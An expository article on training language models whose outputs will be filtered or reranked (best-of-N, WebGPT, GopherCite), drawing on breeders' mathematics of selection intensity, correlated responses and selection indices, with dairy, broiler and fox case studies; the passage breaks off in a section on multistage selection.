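# Training objectives that anticipate later selection and filtering of a model's outputs

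## Why the best single answer and the best selected answer call for different training

Training for later selection is the problem of how to train a model whose outputs will be filtered or ranked before anyone uses them. Most training methods score a model's outputs one at a time, but many deployed systems draw several outputs and keep one, or discard those that fail a check. The model with the best average output may not be the one that gives the best result when eight outputs are drawn and the best is kept, so a designer who knows that selection will follow may want a different training objective. Plant and animal breeders face a similar problem when they cull in rounds on correlated traits, and they have exact mathematics for it.

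### Policies, rewards and selectors

For each prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible outputs y, and it generates an answer by sampling from that distribution. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores instead of examples to copy, call the distribution a policy. A reward r(x, y) is a number that rates an output. It may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. A reward model's score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want, and it contains errors.

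A selector is whatever acts on outputs after generation. A filter is a selector that accepts or rejects each output. DeepMind's question-answering system GopherCite uses a simple filter, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). The system replies "I don't know" if the reward model scores an answer below a fixed threshold. On short factual questions, this raised the share of attempted answers that were good from 80% to 90%, but the system declined a little under a third of the questions.

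A reranker compares several outputs and picks one. The usual method, best-of-N, draws N outputs, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. Some systems filter the outputs first, then choose among those that remain. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, sampled large numbers of programs, then filtered and clustered them by their behaviour to get a small set of submissions. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but the selector still has to identify it.

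Three operations that use the same reward are easy to confuse. Selecting outputs leaves the model unchanged. Training on a reward changes the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Training on selected outputs does both, because the model learns to imitate the good outputs that a selector has picked. GopherCite involved all three. Human raters marked sampled answers as good or bad, and the developers fine-tuned the model on the good ones. They then used reinforcement learning to raise its reward-model score, and at deployment the same reward model picked the best of several answers. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, make their main distinction between methods that pick among outputs and methods that update the model, and they point out that a designer can also select among the outputs of an updated model.

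Training a model on selected outputs also differs from training it for later selection. Some methods teach a model to produce in a single draw what best-of-N would have returned, which makes the selector unnecessary. Others prepare the model for a best-of-N step that will still run at deployment. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) places BOND and BoNBoN in the first group and InfAlign in the second.

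### The standard training problem

Most reinforcement learning on language models starts from one objective:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward of one output drawn from π. In the second, π₀ is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on outputs that the reference would rarely produce. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and β is the amount subtracted from the objective for each nat. Developers include this penalty mainly because the reward is a proxy, and a policy that strays far from the reference tends to produce outputs that the proxy overrates. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian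 Lens* (2026) notes that the objective has the same form whether rewards come from human preferences or automatic checks, and that working algorithms optimise surrogates that only approximate it.

The exact problem has a closed solution:

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as −β · KL(π ‖ q) + β · log Z(x). The second term doesn't depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals q.

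Suppose the reference model gives a good answer (reward 1) with probability 0.1 and a bad one (reward 0) with probability 0.9. At β = 0.5, the good answer's weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to 45%. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ and the bad answer's probability falls almost to zero. Good answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities however small β becomes. The ideal solution therefore preserves variety among correct answers, though training may not do so in practice.

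Selection can produce the same distribution, q, without any training. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows this for a random filter that draws outputs from the reference and accepts each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward r. The accepted outputs follow q exactly. When β is small, the filter rejects nearly all outputs. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives this waste as the reason practitioners use best-of-N, which always returns an output.

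Best-of-N has a formula too. Write F(r) for the fraction of the reference's outputs that score no higher than r. If ties never occur, best-of-N returns y with probability density

N · π₀(y|x) · F(r(x, y))^(N−1)

because y must be among the N draws and the other N − 1 must score lower. This is again a reweighted reference. It solves the standard training problem with log F(r) in place of the reward and β = 1/(N − 1), as Dai and Du point out. They also give its distance from the reference, which is at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats. That comes to 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 3.2 for N = 64.

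Training on a reward and then taking the best of N outputs from the trained model may not deliver the full gains of both, even though training and selection are nearly interchangeable in theory. The standard objective values a policy by its average output, but a selector returns the output it scores highest.

### Two policies and one selector

Suppose the output scores of two policies follow normal distributions. Policy A has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, while policy B has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. B's answers vary much more, but A has the higher expected reward.

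Suppose a selector keeps the best of eight answers. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Breeders call this gap, measured in standard deviations, the selection intensity. For A, the selected answer scores on average 1 + 1.42 × 0.5, or about 1.71. For B, it scores 0.5 + 1.42 × 1.2, or about 2.21.

| Draws N | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Policy A | Policy B |
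|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.51 | 1.74 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.71 | 2.21 |

The ranking reverses at three draws. A developer who trains on expected reward and adds the selector afterwards would choose A and lose half a point at N = 8.

The arithmetic assumes that the selector ranks answers by their real quality, which a reward model does only approximately. Breeders call the correlation between the score used for selection and the quality wanted the accuracy of selection, written here as ρ. If score and quality are jointly normal, the gain from selecting is proportional to ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the two policies are nearly equal on eight draws, with A at about 1.36 and B at about 1.35. At lower values of ρ, A is again the better choice.

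A similar reversal occurs in real models. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, once with the ordinary objective and once with an objective designed for 64 attempts. With a single attempt, the ordinary model solved 15.8% of problems and the other solved 13.5%. On pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct, the ordinary model reached 59.8% and the other 67.6%. The second model overtakes the ordinary one somewhere between four and eight attempts. Standard errors are as large as about two points, so the gain at 64 attempts is better supported than the loss at one. Pass@64 also assumes a perfect selector, which is the case most favourable to B.

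### WebGPT and GopherCite

The question of how to train for a selector came out of a disappointing result in 2021. It belongs to the history of the subject, since the models are many generations old. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what they found. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, a step known as behaviour cloning. They then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 human comparisons between answers. From there they used the reward model in two ways: as the reward for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the cloned model, and as the reranker in best-of-N with 4, 16 or 64 answers. (They call the reranking "rejection sampling",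 a name that others keep for the accept-or-reject filter.)

With the largest model, human raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the cloned model 68% of the time, and preferred a single answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning to that same baseline 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-N gave little benefit over best-of-N alone, and the team left reinforcement learning out of the models in their main evaluations.

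Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection did better than training. Best-of-64 uses more computation per question. The web is unpredictable, and a system that makes 64 attempts can visit many more sites and judge in hindsight which visits were useful. The comparisons used to train the reward model came mostly from cloned and reranked models, so its scores may have been less reliable on the outputs of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, which reranking doesn't. These differences make the comparison uneven, and the extra computation alone could account for much of the gap. But best-of-64 can't have won by moving further from the cloned model, because the team stopped the largest reinforcement-learning run at about 12 nats, and by the formula above best-of-64 moves at most 3.2.

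They suggested two reasons why the combination failed. One was that training and reranking optimised the same reward model, whose errors either can exploit. The other was that reinforcement learning lowers the policy's entropy, making its outputs less varied and leaving the reranker less to choose from. They named adapting the training objective to the later selection as a direction for future research. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) later gave a general form of such an objective in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. Their inference-aware objective maximises the expected reward of a draw from I(π, x), the distribution of the output that remains after the selector has acted on the policy π for prompt x, whereas the standard objective uses a draw from π.

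GopherCite, an older system that DeepMind developed partly in parallel with WebGPT, gave a more mixed result. Menick and colleagues built it on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher and had it support each answer with a verbatim quotation. Raters judged whether each answer was both plausible and supported by its quotation. The test used 115 short factual questions from Natural Questions and 121 questions from ELI5. The table gives the percentage of answers that met both criteria.

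| Questions | Training | One answer | After reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Supervised fine-tuning | 50.4 | 80.0 (best of 64) |
| Natural Questions | Reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 74.8 (best of 64) |
| ELI5 | Supervised fine-tuning | 36.4 | 57.9 (best of 64) |
| ELI5 | Reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 66.9 (best of 16) |

When the model gave a single answer, reinforcement learning improved results by about ten points on both Natural Questions and ELI5. With reranking, reinforcement learning made results five points worse on Natural Questions but nine points better on ELI5. The 90% confidence intervals extend six to eight points either side of each figure, so the reversal on Natural Questions could be chance. Still, the ELI5 result shows that selection doesn't always cancel the benefit of training.

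Menick and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the Natural Questions result. Reinforcement learning may have reduced the diversity of the model's answers, as WebGPT's developers thought. Or it may just have tuned the model towards ELI5, because that stage of training used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions. The second hypothesis would explain the split between the datasets even if diversity had not fallen. On ELI5, raters found a smaller share of the reinforcement-learned model's selected answers plausible as the number of candidates grew. This points towards the reward model, because a reranker with a flawed score can select worse answers from a larger pool. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns more generally that a larger number of candidates makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

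Two explanations could account for why the gains from training and selection don't add up, and neither system's experiments could separate them. Training may use up the variation that the selector needs, turning something like policy B into something like policy A and shrinking the standard deviation. Or training and the selector may share the same errors, which shrinks ρ. A policy trained on a reward model favours the answers which that model overrates, and the same model will pass those answers when it is used as the selector. If lost variation is the problem, an objective that preserves spread should help even when the selector uses the training reward. But if the problem is shared errors, more spread only gives the selector more mistakes to pick, and the designer would do better to keep some signal out of training and save it for the selector.

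## How selecting on one trait changes others: the breeder's equation and its record

Selecting the highest-scoring answer also changes every feature correlated with the score. If a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, users will see longer answers, whether or not anyone wanted them. Breeders can predict the size of such side effects from a few measurable quantities. Their formula also works for best-of-N if we remove the inheritance terms.

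### The breeder's equation

Suppose a breeder weighs a flock of sheep and breeds only from the heaviest. The flock averages 60 kg and the chosen parents average 66 kg, so the selection differential, S, is 6 kg. The next generation will average less than 66 kg, because some of the parents owed their weight to good pasture or luck, which they can't pass on.

What a parent does pass on is its breeding value, A, the total of the average effects of its genes, measured from the population mean. A lamb's expected value is the average of its parents' breeding values. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the measured trait that comes from variation in breeding values:

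h² = σ_A² / σ_P²

Here σ_A is the standard deviation of the breeding values, and σ_P is the standard deviation of the measured trait, which geneticists call the phenotype.

The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gets from these definitions to the breeder's equation in two steps. The best linear prediction of an animal's breeding value from its measured value z is h²(z − μ), where μ is the population mean. Averaged over the chosen parents, z − μ becomes S, so the mean of the next generation moves by

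R = h² · S

R is the response to selection. If the heritability of weight is 0.4, the flock gains 2.4 of the 6 kg.

The equation assumes that offspring values rise in a straight line with parental values. If the line bends, two groups of parents with the same mean can have offspring with different means, and S no longer holds enough information to predict the response. (A more general identity, the Price equation, does without this assumption.)

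S depends on how variable the flock is as well as on how strict the breeder is. Dividing it by σ_P gives the selection intensity, i. For a normally distributed trait, the intensity depends only on the fraction kept: 1.40 for the top 20%, 1.76 for the top 10% and 2.06 for the top 5%. Since S = i · σ_P and h = σ_A / σ_P, the breeder's equation becomes

R = i · h² · σ_P = i · h · σ_A

In the last form, h is the correlation between an animal's measured value and its breeding value. This is the accuracy of selection when the breeder uses the animal's own measurement. A breeder who selects on something else, such as the milk yield of a bull's sisters, replaces h with the accuracy of that measure. In general, response equals intensity times accuracy times the genetic standard deviation.

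Breeders often have to give up some intensity to gain accuracy. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* simulates 20 animals with a trait of heritability 0.1 and keeps the best five. When chosen on a single measurement, the five exceed the average by 11.23 units. When chosen on the mean of five measurements, they exceed it by only 5.39, but the expected response is larger, at 1.50 units against 1.12, because less of their apparent superiority is noise. However, a breeder who is limited to 500 measurements and needs 50 parents could measure 500 animals once and keep a tenth of them, with an intensity of 1.75, or measure 100 animals five times and keep half, with an intensity of 0.79. For the simulated trait, repeated measurement multiplies accuracy by 1.67 but cuts intensity by more than half, so single measurements give the larger expected response. A developer with a fixed budget for human ratings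 must likewise choose between rating more answers and rating each one more carefully.

### The correlated response

Now add a second trait, Y, which the breeder ignores while selecting on X. Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, derives the change in Y from the same ingredients. Selection on X raises the mean breeding value for X by i · h_X · σ_AX. For each unit of that rise, the breeding value for Y changes on average by r_A · σ_AY / σ_AX, which is the slope of the line that predicts one breeding value from the other. Multiplying the two cancels σ_AX, and replacing σ_AY with h_Y · σ_PY gives the correlated response:

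CR_Y = i · h_X · h_Y · r_A · σ_PY

- i is the selection intensity on X.
- h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities.
- r_A is the genetic correlation, the correlation between animals' breeding values for X and for Y.
- σ_PY is the standard deviation of Y as measured.

Suppose a breeder keeps the top 20% on X, so that i = 1.40. The heritabilities are 0.40 for X and 0.25 for Y, the genetic correlation is −0.4, and Y has a standard deviation of 10. Then

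CR_Y = 1.40 × 0.632 × 0.50 × (−0.4) × 10 ≈ −1.8

Each generation, X gains 0.56 of a standard deviation and Y loses about 0.18. The loss is small enough to miss in any one year, but it adds up to almost 18 units after ten generations if the heritabilities and the correlation hold steady.

The breeder may not see it coming, because the correlation visible in the herd is not r_A. Walsh splits the measured correlation, r_P, into a genetic and an environmental part:

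r_P = r_A · h_X · h_Y + r_E · √((1 − h_X²)(1 − h_Y²))

The environmental correlation, r_E, arises because the same conditions affect both traits in an animal. A well-fed animal, for example, may do well on both X and Y. If r_E is +0.4 in the example, r_P is about +0.14, and the parents selected for X exceed the herd mean on Y by about 2 units. Their offspring still fall 1.8 units below it. Multiplying the parents' advantage on Y by the heritability of Y would have wrongly predicted a gain.

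### Several traits at once

With more than two traits, breeders write the same relationship with matrices:

R = G · β

R now lists the response of every trait. G is a table with the variances of the traits' breeding values on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The selection gradient, β, lists how strongly selection acts on each trait while the others stay fixed. For two traits, the first response is R₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂, the sum of a direct and a correlated response. The gradient is β = P⁻¹S, where S lists the selection differentials and P is the table of variances and covariances of the traits as measured. Multiplying by P⁻¹ removes the part of each differential that comes only from correlation with other traits.

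LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* works through a study of Darwin's finches. Researchers measured 634 medium ground finches in 1976, and only 15% of them survived to 1977. The survivors had longer bills than average, even though the selection gradient for bill length was slightly negative, at −0.14. This was because the gradients for body weight and bill depth were clearly positive, at 0.48 and 0.53, and heavy birds with deep bills also tend to have long ones. Bill length rose in the next generation too, from 10.63 to 10.95 mm, because its genetic correlations with the other two traits are at least 0.9.

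A developer who inspects the answers a selector picked can draw the wrong conclusion in the same way. If the picked answers are longer than average, the score may reward length itself, or it may reward thoroughness, which takes more words. To tell the two apart, the developer has to regress the score on several features at once.

Correlations between traits can also prevent any response to selection. Walsh gives a case in which selection favours an increase in one trait and a decrease in another, and both have plenty of genetic variation. The predicted changes are +20 and −40 when each trait is considered alone. Neither trait actually changes, because their breeding values are perfectly correlated and no animal has the combination the breeder wants.

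### When indirect selection beats direct selection

A breeder can also use a correlated response on purpose, by selecting on X in order to improve Y. Dividing the correlated response in Y by the direct response shows when this works better than selecting on Y itself:

i_X · h_X · r_A > i_Y · h_Y

Since r_A can't exceed 1, selecting on X improves Y more than selecting on Y directly only if X has a higher heritability, perhaps because Y is difficult to measure precisely, or if the breeder can select on X more intensely. For example, a breeder can't select as intensely on milk yield as on a trait both sexes express, because only cows produce milk.

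Without such an advantage, direct selection usually produces the larger gain. In *Quantitative genetic analysis reveals potential to breed for improved white clover growth*, Weith, Jahufer and colleagues (2022) compared direct and indirect selection using two clover traits with similar heritabilities and a genetic correlation of 0.62. The traits were shoot weight and symbiotic potential, which compares a plant's growth on nitrogen from root bacteria with its growth on fertiliser. They predicted that selecting the top 5% of plant families on symbiotic potential would improve it by 17% per cycle, while selecting on shoot weight would improve it by 13%.

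### The same algebra for best-of-N

Analyzing best-of-N requires less of this theory, because the selected answer goes straight to the user and there is no next generation. The relevant quantity is how far selected answers differ from unselected ones, which corresponds to the selection differential S rather than the response to selection R.

Let ρ be the correlation between an answer's score and some trait, such as its length. If the two are jointly normal, an answer whose score is one standard deviation above average has, on average, a trait value ρ standard deviations above average. The best of N answers has a score i_N standard deviations above the mean, where i_N is the selection intensity for N draws. The trait therefore shifts by

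i_N · ρ · σ_trait

For N = 16, i_N is 1.77. A trait that correlates 0.3 with the score shifts by 1.77 × 0.3, or about 0.53 standard deviations. If that trait is length, and a model's answers to a question average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the selected answers will average about 353 words.

| Draws N | Intensity i_N | Shift at ρ = 0.1 | Shift at ρ = 0.3 | Shift at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
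| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 1.17 |

A moderate shift in a trait's mean can make extreme values much more common. If the trait is normally distributed, about 2.3% of unselected answers lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 selection on a score that correlates 0.3 with the trait raises that share to a little over 6%.

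When the trait is quality, ρ is the accuracy of selection, and the formula can be used to work out when a less accurate proxy will choose better answers than a careful judge. Suppose human raters pick the best of four answers with an accuracy of 0.9, and a reward model picks the best of 64 with an accuracy of 0.5. The selection intensities are 1.03 and 2.34, so the raters' choice is 0.93 standard deviations better than average and the reward model's is 1.17 better. Indirect selection can beat direct selection in livestock for the same reason, when it allows a higher intensity. But the higher intensity also applies to every other trait that correlates with the reward model's score, so its choice shifts those traits too.

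ρ should be the correlation among answers to the same prompt, because selection chooses among those answers. A correlation pooled over many prompts can have the wrong sign. For example, if hard questions draw long answers and low scores, length and score may be negatively correlated across the pool even though longer answers score higher on any single question.

Joint normality is a strong assumption. Some traits, such as whether an answer contains an invented citation, are either present or absent. For others, the relationship with the score may become nonlinear among the highest scores, where a reward model's errors matter most. The formula works best as a first estimate, which a developer can check by running best-of-16 on a sample of prompts and comparing the selected answers with randomly chosen ones.

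A model's output has no breeding value, so heritability, genetic correlation and environmental correlation don't apply to best-of-N selection. The single number ρ replaces the product h_X · h_Y · r_A. That product is often small. With heritabilities of 0.40 and 0.25, for example, it can't exceed 0.32 even when the genetic correlation is perfect. Best-of-N doesn't shrink side effects in this way, so they reach the user in full. But they don't accumulate, because the model answers the next prompt exactly as it would have without the selector, whereas each generation of a herd starts where the last one left off.

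Something like inheritance returns when a developer trains the model on the selected answers. A model that learned to imitate them perfectly would take on the whole shift. If training transfers only part of the shift, the developer could measure that fraction and call it heritability, but it would not be a ratio of variances. It would depend on factors such as the learning rate and the amount of data, and it might be quite different for length and for accuracy. The nearest biological case is selection among clones, which pass on their entire genotype. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* notes that clones can respond more than sexually reproducing animals in the first generation, but that selection among them soon runs out of variation because they do not reshuffle their genes to renew it.

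### Fertility in dairy cows

American Holstein cows provide the best-documented correlated response. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that annual milk yield rose 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg per cow. Fertility fell almost linearly over the same period, and cows in 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive than cows in 1964.

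An experiment at the University of Minnesota leaves little doubt that selection for milk, rather than changes in feeding or housing, caused most of this decline in fertility. Starting in 1964, the university kept a group of Holsteins without any selection, under the same management as a group it selected for milk. Few cases in breeding have such a good control. Milk yield and fertility both followed the national trend in the selected group but did not change in the unselected one.

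*Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that breeders selected hard for milk because they believed better management would make up for any genetic loss of fertility, but it didn't. Fertility also seemed a poor target for selection because its heritability is so low. Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production in the Age*, report heritabilities of 0.05 for fertility and 0.4 for protein yield in Israeli Holsteins, and a genetic correlation of −0.38 between the two traits. But a trait with low heritability can still change when breeders select on a correlated trait. With these figures, selection on protein yield lowers fertility slightly faster than equally intense selection on fertility would raise it, since 0.38 × √(0.40/0.05) is about 1.07.

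Breeders remedied this by adding fertility to the selection index, the weighted sum of traits they use to rank their animals. Norway did so in 1972, Israel in 2000 and the United States in 2003. Breeders can also set the weights so that one trait stays constant, which makes a restricted index. Weller and colleagues measure fertility in Israel by conception status, which is 100 divided by the number of inseminations a cow needs. The mean breeding value for this trait rose by 2.9 points between 2000 and 2018 but by only 1.8 points over the whole period from 1981 to 2018, so it must have fallen by about a point before the index changed.

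Israeli cows' genes for fertility improved, but their average conception status fell from 55.6% for cows born in 1983 to 46.5% for those born in 2018. Something in their environment or management must have outweighed the genetic gain. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that pregnancy rates in the United States have risen since 2000 by more than genetics can explain, and attributes part of the rise to better insemination programmes. A breeder who judged the new index only by pregnancy rates would have concluded that it had failed in Israel and would have overestimated its effect in the United States.

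### Leg trouble in fast-growing chickens

Over half a century, breeders selected meat chickens, or broilers, for faster growth, and daily growth rose from 25 g to 100 g. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports that of 51,000 birds from 176 commercial flocks, assessed at an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. These figures probably understate the problem, since farmers had already culled some of the lame birds.

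The usual explanation is mechanical. *In pursuit of a better broiler* attributes most of the damage to muscle that grows faster than the bone beneath it. Broilers reach a market weight of about 2 kg at ever younger ages, but their skeletons still mature at 23 to 27 weeks. The extra weight also moves the bird's centre of gravity forward. *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Broilers* cites an experiment with 328 birds of one commercial strain, in which the share with a gait score of 2 or worse rose from 8.8% in week six to 85% in week nine. In the breeder's formula, r_A includes both this kind of mechanical link and the effects of genes that act separately on growth and on bone, without distinguishing between them.

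The evidence that selection for growth caused the leg trouble is weaker than the evidence for dairy cows. The survey by Knowles and colleagues covers one point in time and has no unselected line for comparison. Fast-growing strains do walk worse than slow-growing ones in most comparisons, but the review *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* warns against blaming selection for growth alone. Breeders changed body weight, breast muscle and body proportions together, and feeding, infection and housing also affect the legs. No one has separated the effect of growth rate from these other factors.

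Poultry breeders, like dairy breeders, responded by selecting on the neglected trait. *Genetic basis of leg health and its relationship with body weight* reports that the breeding company Aviagen Turkeys began selecting on gait and other leg traits in the 1970s, and that chicken breeders have also long selected for leg health.

### The farm foxes

The best-known and most disputed case is an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in 1959, breeding farmed silver foxes for tameness alone. *Human Social Evolution* reports that the experimenters kept about the tamest 10% of each generation. This corresponds to a selection intensity of about 1.76. Within six generations, according to *The domestication of the larynx*, some of the foxes wagged their tails, and some had white spots, floppy ears or curly tails. Later generations had shorter snouts and legs, a less active stress-hormone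 system and no strict breeding season. The experimenters had not selected for any of these traits, and many accounts treat the foxes as proof that selecting for tameness also produces a whole set of other traits.

Lord and colleagues have challenged that reading in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*. They point out that the founding foxes came from a fur farm, not the wild, and already showed some of the traits the experiment later became famous for. The experimenters had also started with a small number of unusually friendly animals. In a group that small, a trait such as white spotting can become common by chance, and the correlated-response formula doesn't account for such changes.

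Skull measurements partly support the critics. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* compares wild foxes, farmed foxes not selected for tameness, and the tame line. The wild foxes differ more from both farmed groups than the farmed groups differ from each other, so much of the change in skull shape came before 1959. The tame and unselected farmed foxes still differ significantly, but the samples are small.

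Defenders of the experiment answer that finding traits of domestication in the founders is not evidence that such traits don't exist. When the experiment began, farmers had bred these foxes in captivity for about 50 years and may have been domesticating them without meaning to. Selection for tameness in wild-caught rats has also changed behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry that nobody selected for. Selecting for tameness probably does change other traits, but the fox experiment can't show by how much. A trait already present in the founders could have become more common through selection or chance, and a comparison with wild foxes includes changes from decades of fur farming. The Minnesota cows don't have this problem, because both lines started from the same kind of animal in 1964 and lived under the same conditions.

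### Where the correlations come from

A genetic correlation can arise because one gene affects two traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. For example, Ma and colleagues describe a variant of the cattle gene DGAT1 that raises fat yield and lowers milk and protein yields. Its frequency rose from 7% to 29% in the 20 years after 1964, while breeders selected mainly for milk and fat. The frequency has changed little since the mid-1980s, apparently because selection for fat favors the variant and selection for protein disfavors it.

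Traits can also go together because their genes lie close to each other on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit them together. The University of New England's course notes, *Genetic Correlation*, call this linkage. When selection makes one linked gene more common, its neighbours become more common too. Reproduction reshuffles chromosome segments, which gradually separates linked genes but cannot separate two effects of the same gene. With linked genes, a breeder can look for animals that inherited a useful gene without its harmful neighbour.

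Both mechanisms probably contributed to the decline in Holstein fertility. Ma and colleagues compared the estimated effects of about 60,000 genetic markers on milk yield and on pregnancy rate, and found a correlation of −0.27. Among chromosome regions that selection had changed, the correlation was −0.30 in those containing or near a known fertility gene and −0.21 in the rest. They take the stronger correlation near fertility genes as support for hitchhiking. But the difference is modest, and a marker close to two separate genes looks much like a marker for one gene with two effects. Weller and colleagues found almost no relationship between marker effects on protein yield and on conception status in Israeli cattle, even though the genetic correlation between the traits was −0.38. Their estimates came from only about 1,600 bulls, so noise could have hidden a relationship.

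Mating patterns can create a correlation between two traits even when their genes are neither shared nor neighbouring. If some females prefer long-tailed males, their offspring tend to inherit the genes for both long tails and the preference. Selection for longer tails will then strengthen the preference too (LibreTexts).

Selection can also change the correlation on which the predictions depend. The geneticist Douglas Falconer argued in 1960 that selection for two traits at once first fixes the gene variants that improve both. The remaining variation then comes increasingly from genes that improve one trait at the expense of the other, which pushes the genetic correlation in a negative direction. *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* simulates cattle in which every gene under selection benefits both milk yield and fertility. The correlation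 fell from about 0.65 to 0.34 over 50 generations of selection for both. Weller and colleagues looked for the same effect in real cows born between 1988 and 2016, but the correlation between protein yield and conception status stayed between −0.37 and −0.38. That period covers only a few generations of cattle, and fertility was in the selection index for only about half of it.

The cause of a correlation between two traits doesn't affect how much best-of-N selection on one shifts the other. The cause does matter to a developer who wants to remove the side effect, because a model may be able to learn thoroughness without length, just as a breeder may find a useful gene separated from the harmful one beside it. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, so a measured correlation will still hold for the same prompts. Once the developer trains the model on the selected answers, they have to measure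 the correlation again.

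## Selection in stages when the traits are correlated

Dairy breeders usually choose bulls in stages, a method they call multistage selection. A bull's pedigree is available at birth and a DNA test costs little, but his daughters' milk records cost thousands of euros and take years to arrive. Breeders therefore cull on the cheap information first and collect milk records only for the bulls that remain. Language-model systems that filter outputs before reranking them work the same way. The first stage changes the variances and correlations of the traits among the remaining candidates, and the gain from the second stage depends on these new values.

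### One score from several traits

A breeder who culls on several traits needs a rule for combining them. Suppose an animal's overall merit is H = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …, where each g is the animal's breeding value for one trait and each w is the worth of one unit of that trait. The breeder can observe only the measured traits x, not the breeding values, and so must choose weights b for a selection index, I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and rank the animals on it.

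The covariance between the index and merit is b′Gw, and the variance of the index is b′Pb, where G and P are the genetic and measured covariance tables introduced earlier. The response in merit is therefore

R = i · b′Gw / √(b′Pb)

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the Smith–Hazel index:

b = P⁻¹Gw

Any positive multiple of these weights ranks the animals identically. The product Gw gives each measured trait's covariance with merit, and multiplying by P⁻¹ keeps correlated measurements from counting twice. The weights are the coefficients from regressing merit on the measured traits. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, separate two claims about the index. It is the best linear predictor of merit whatever the shape of the distributions, as long as the breeder knows the means and covariances.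 If index and merit are jointly normal, its top scorers also have the highest average merit.

Traits X and Y from the earlier example of a correlated response show how the weights behave. Suppose the breeder again keeps the top 20%, but now values one standard deviation of X as much as one standard deviation of Y.

| Weights on X and Y | Change in X | Change in Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X only | +0.56 | −0.18 | 0.38 |
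| Equal | +0.25 | +0.11 | 0.37 |
| Smith–Hazel (3 to 1) | +0.46 | −0.06 | 0.40 |

The Smith–Hazel index gives X three times the weight of Y, mostly because X is more heritable. Y still falls slightly, even though the breeder values the two traits equally.

The equal weighting is an example of a base index, which weights each trait by its worth and ignores the covariances. Marulanda, Mi and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection*, calculated expected gains for hybrid wheat and found almost no difference between the base and Smith–Hazel indices. They recommend the base index because breeders seldom have good estimates of all the covariances that the Smith–Hazel weights require.

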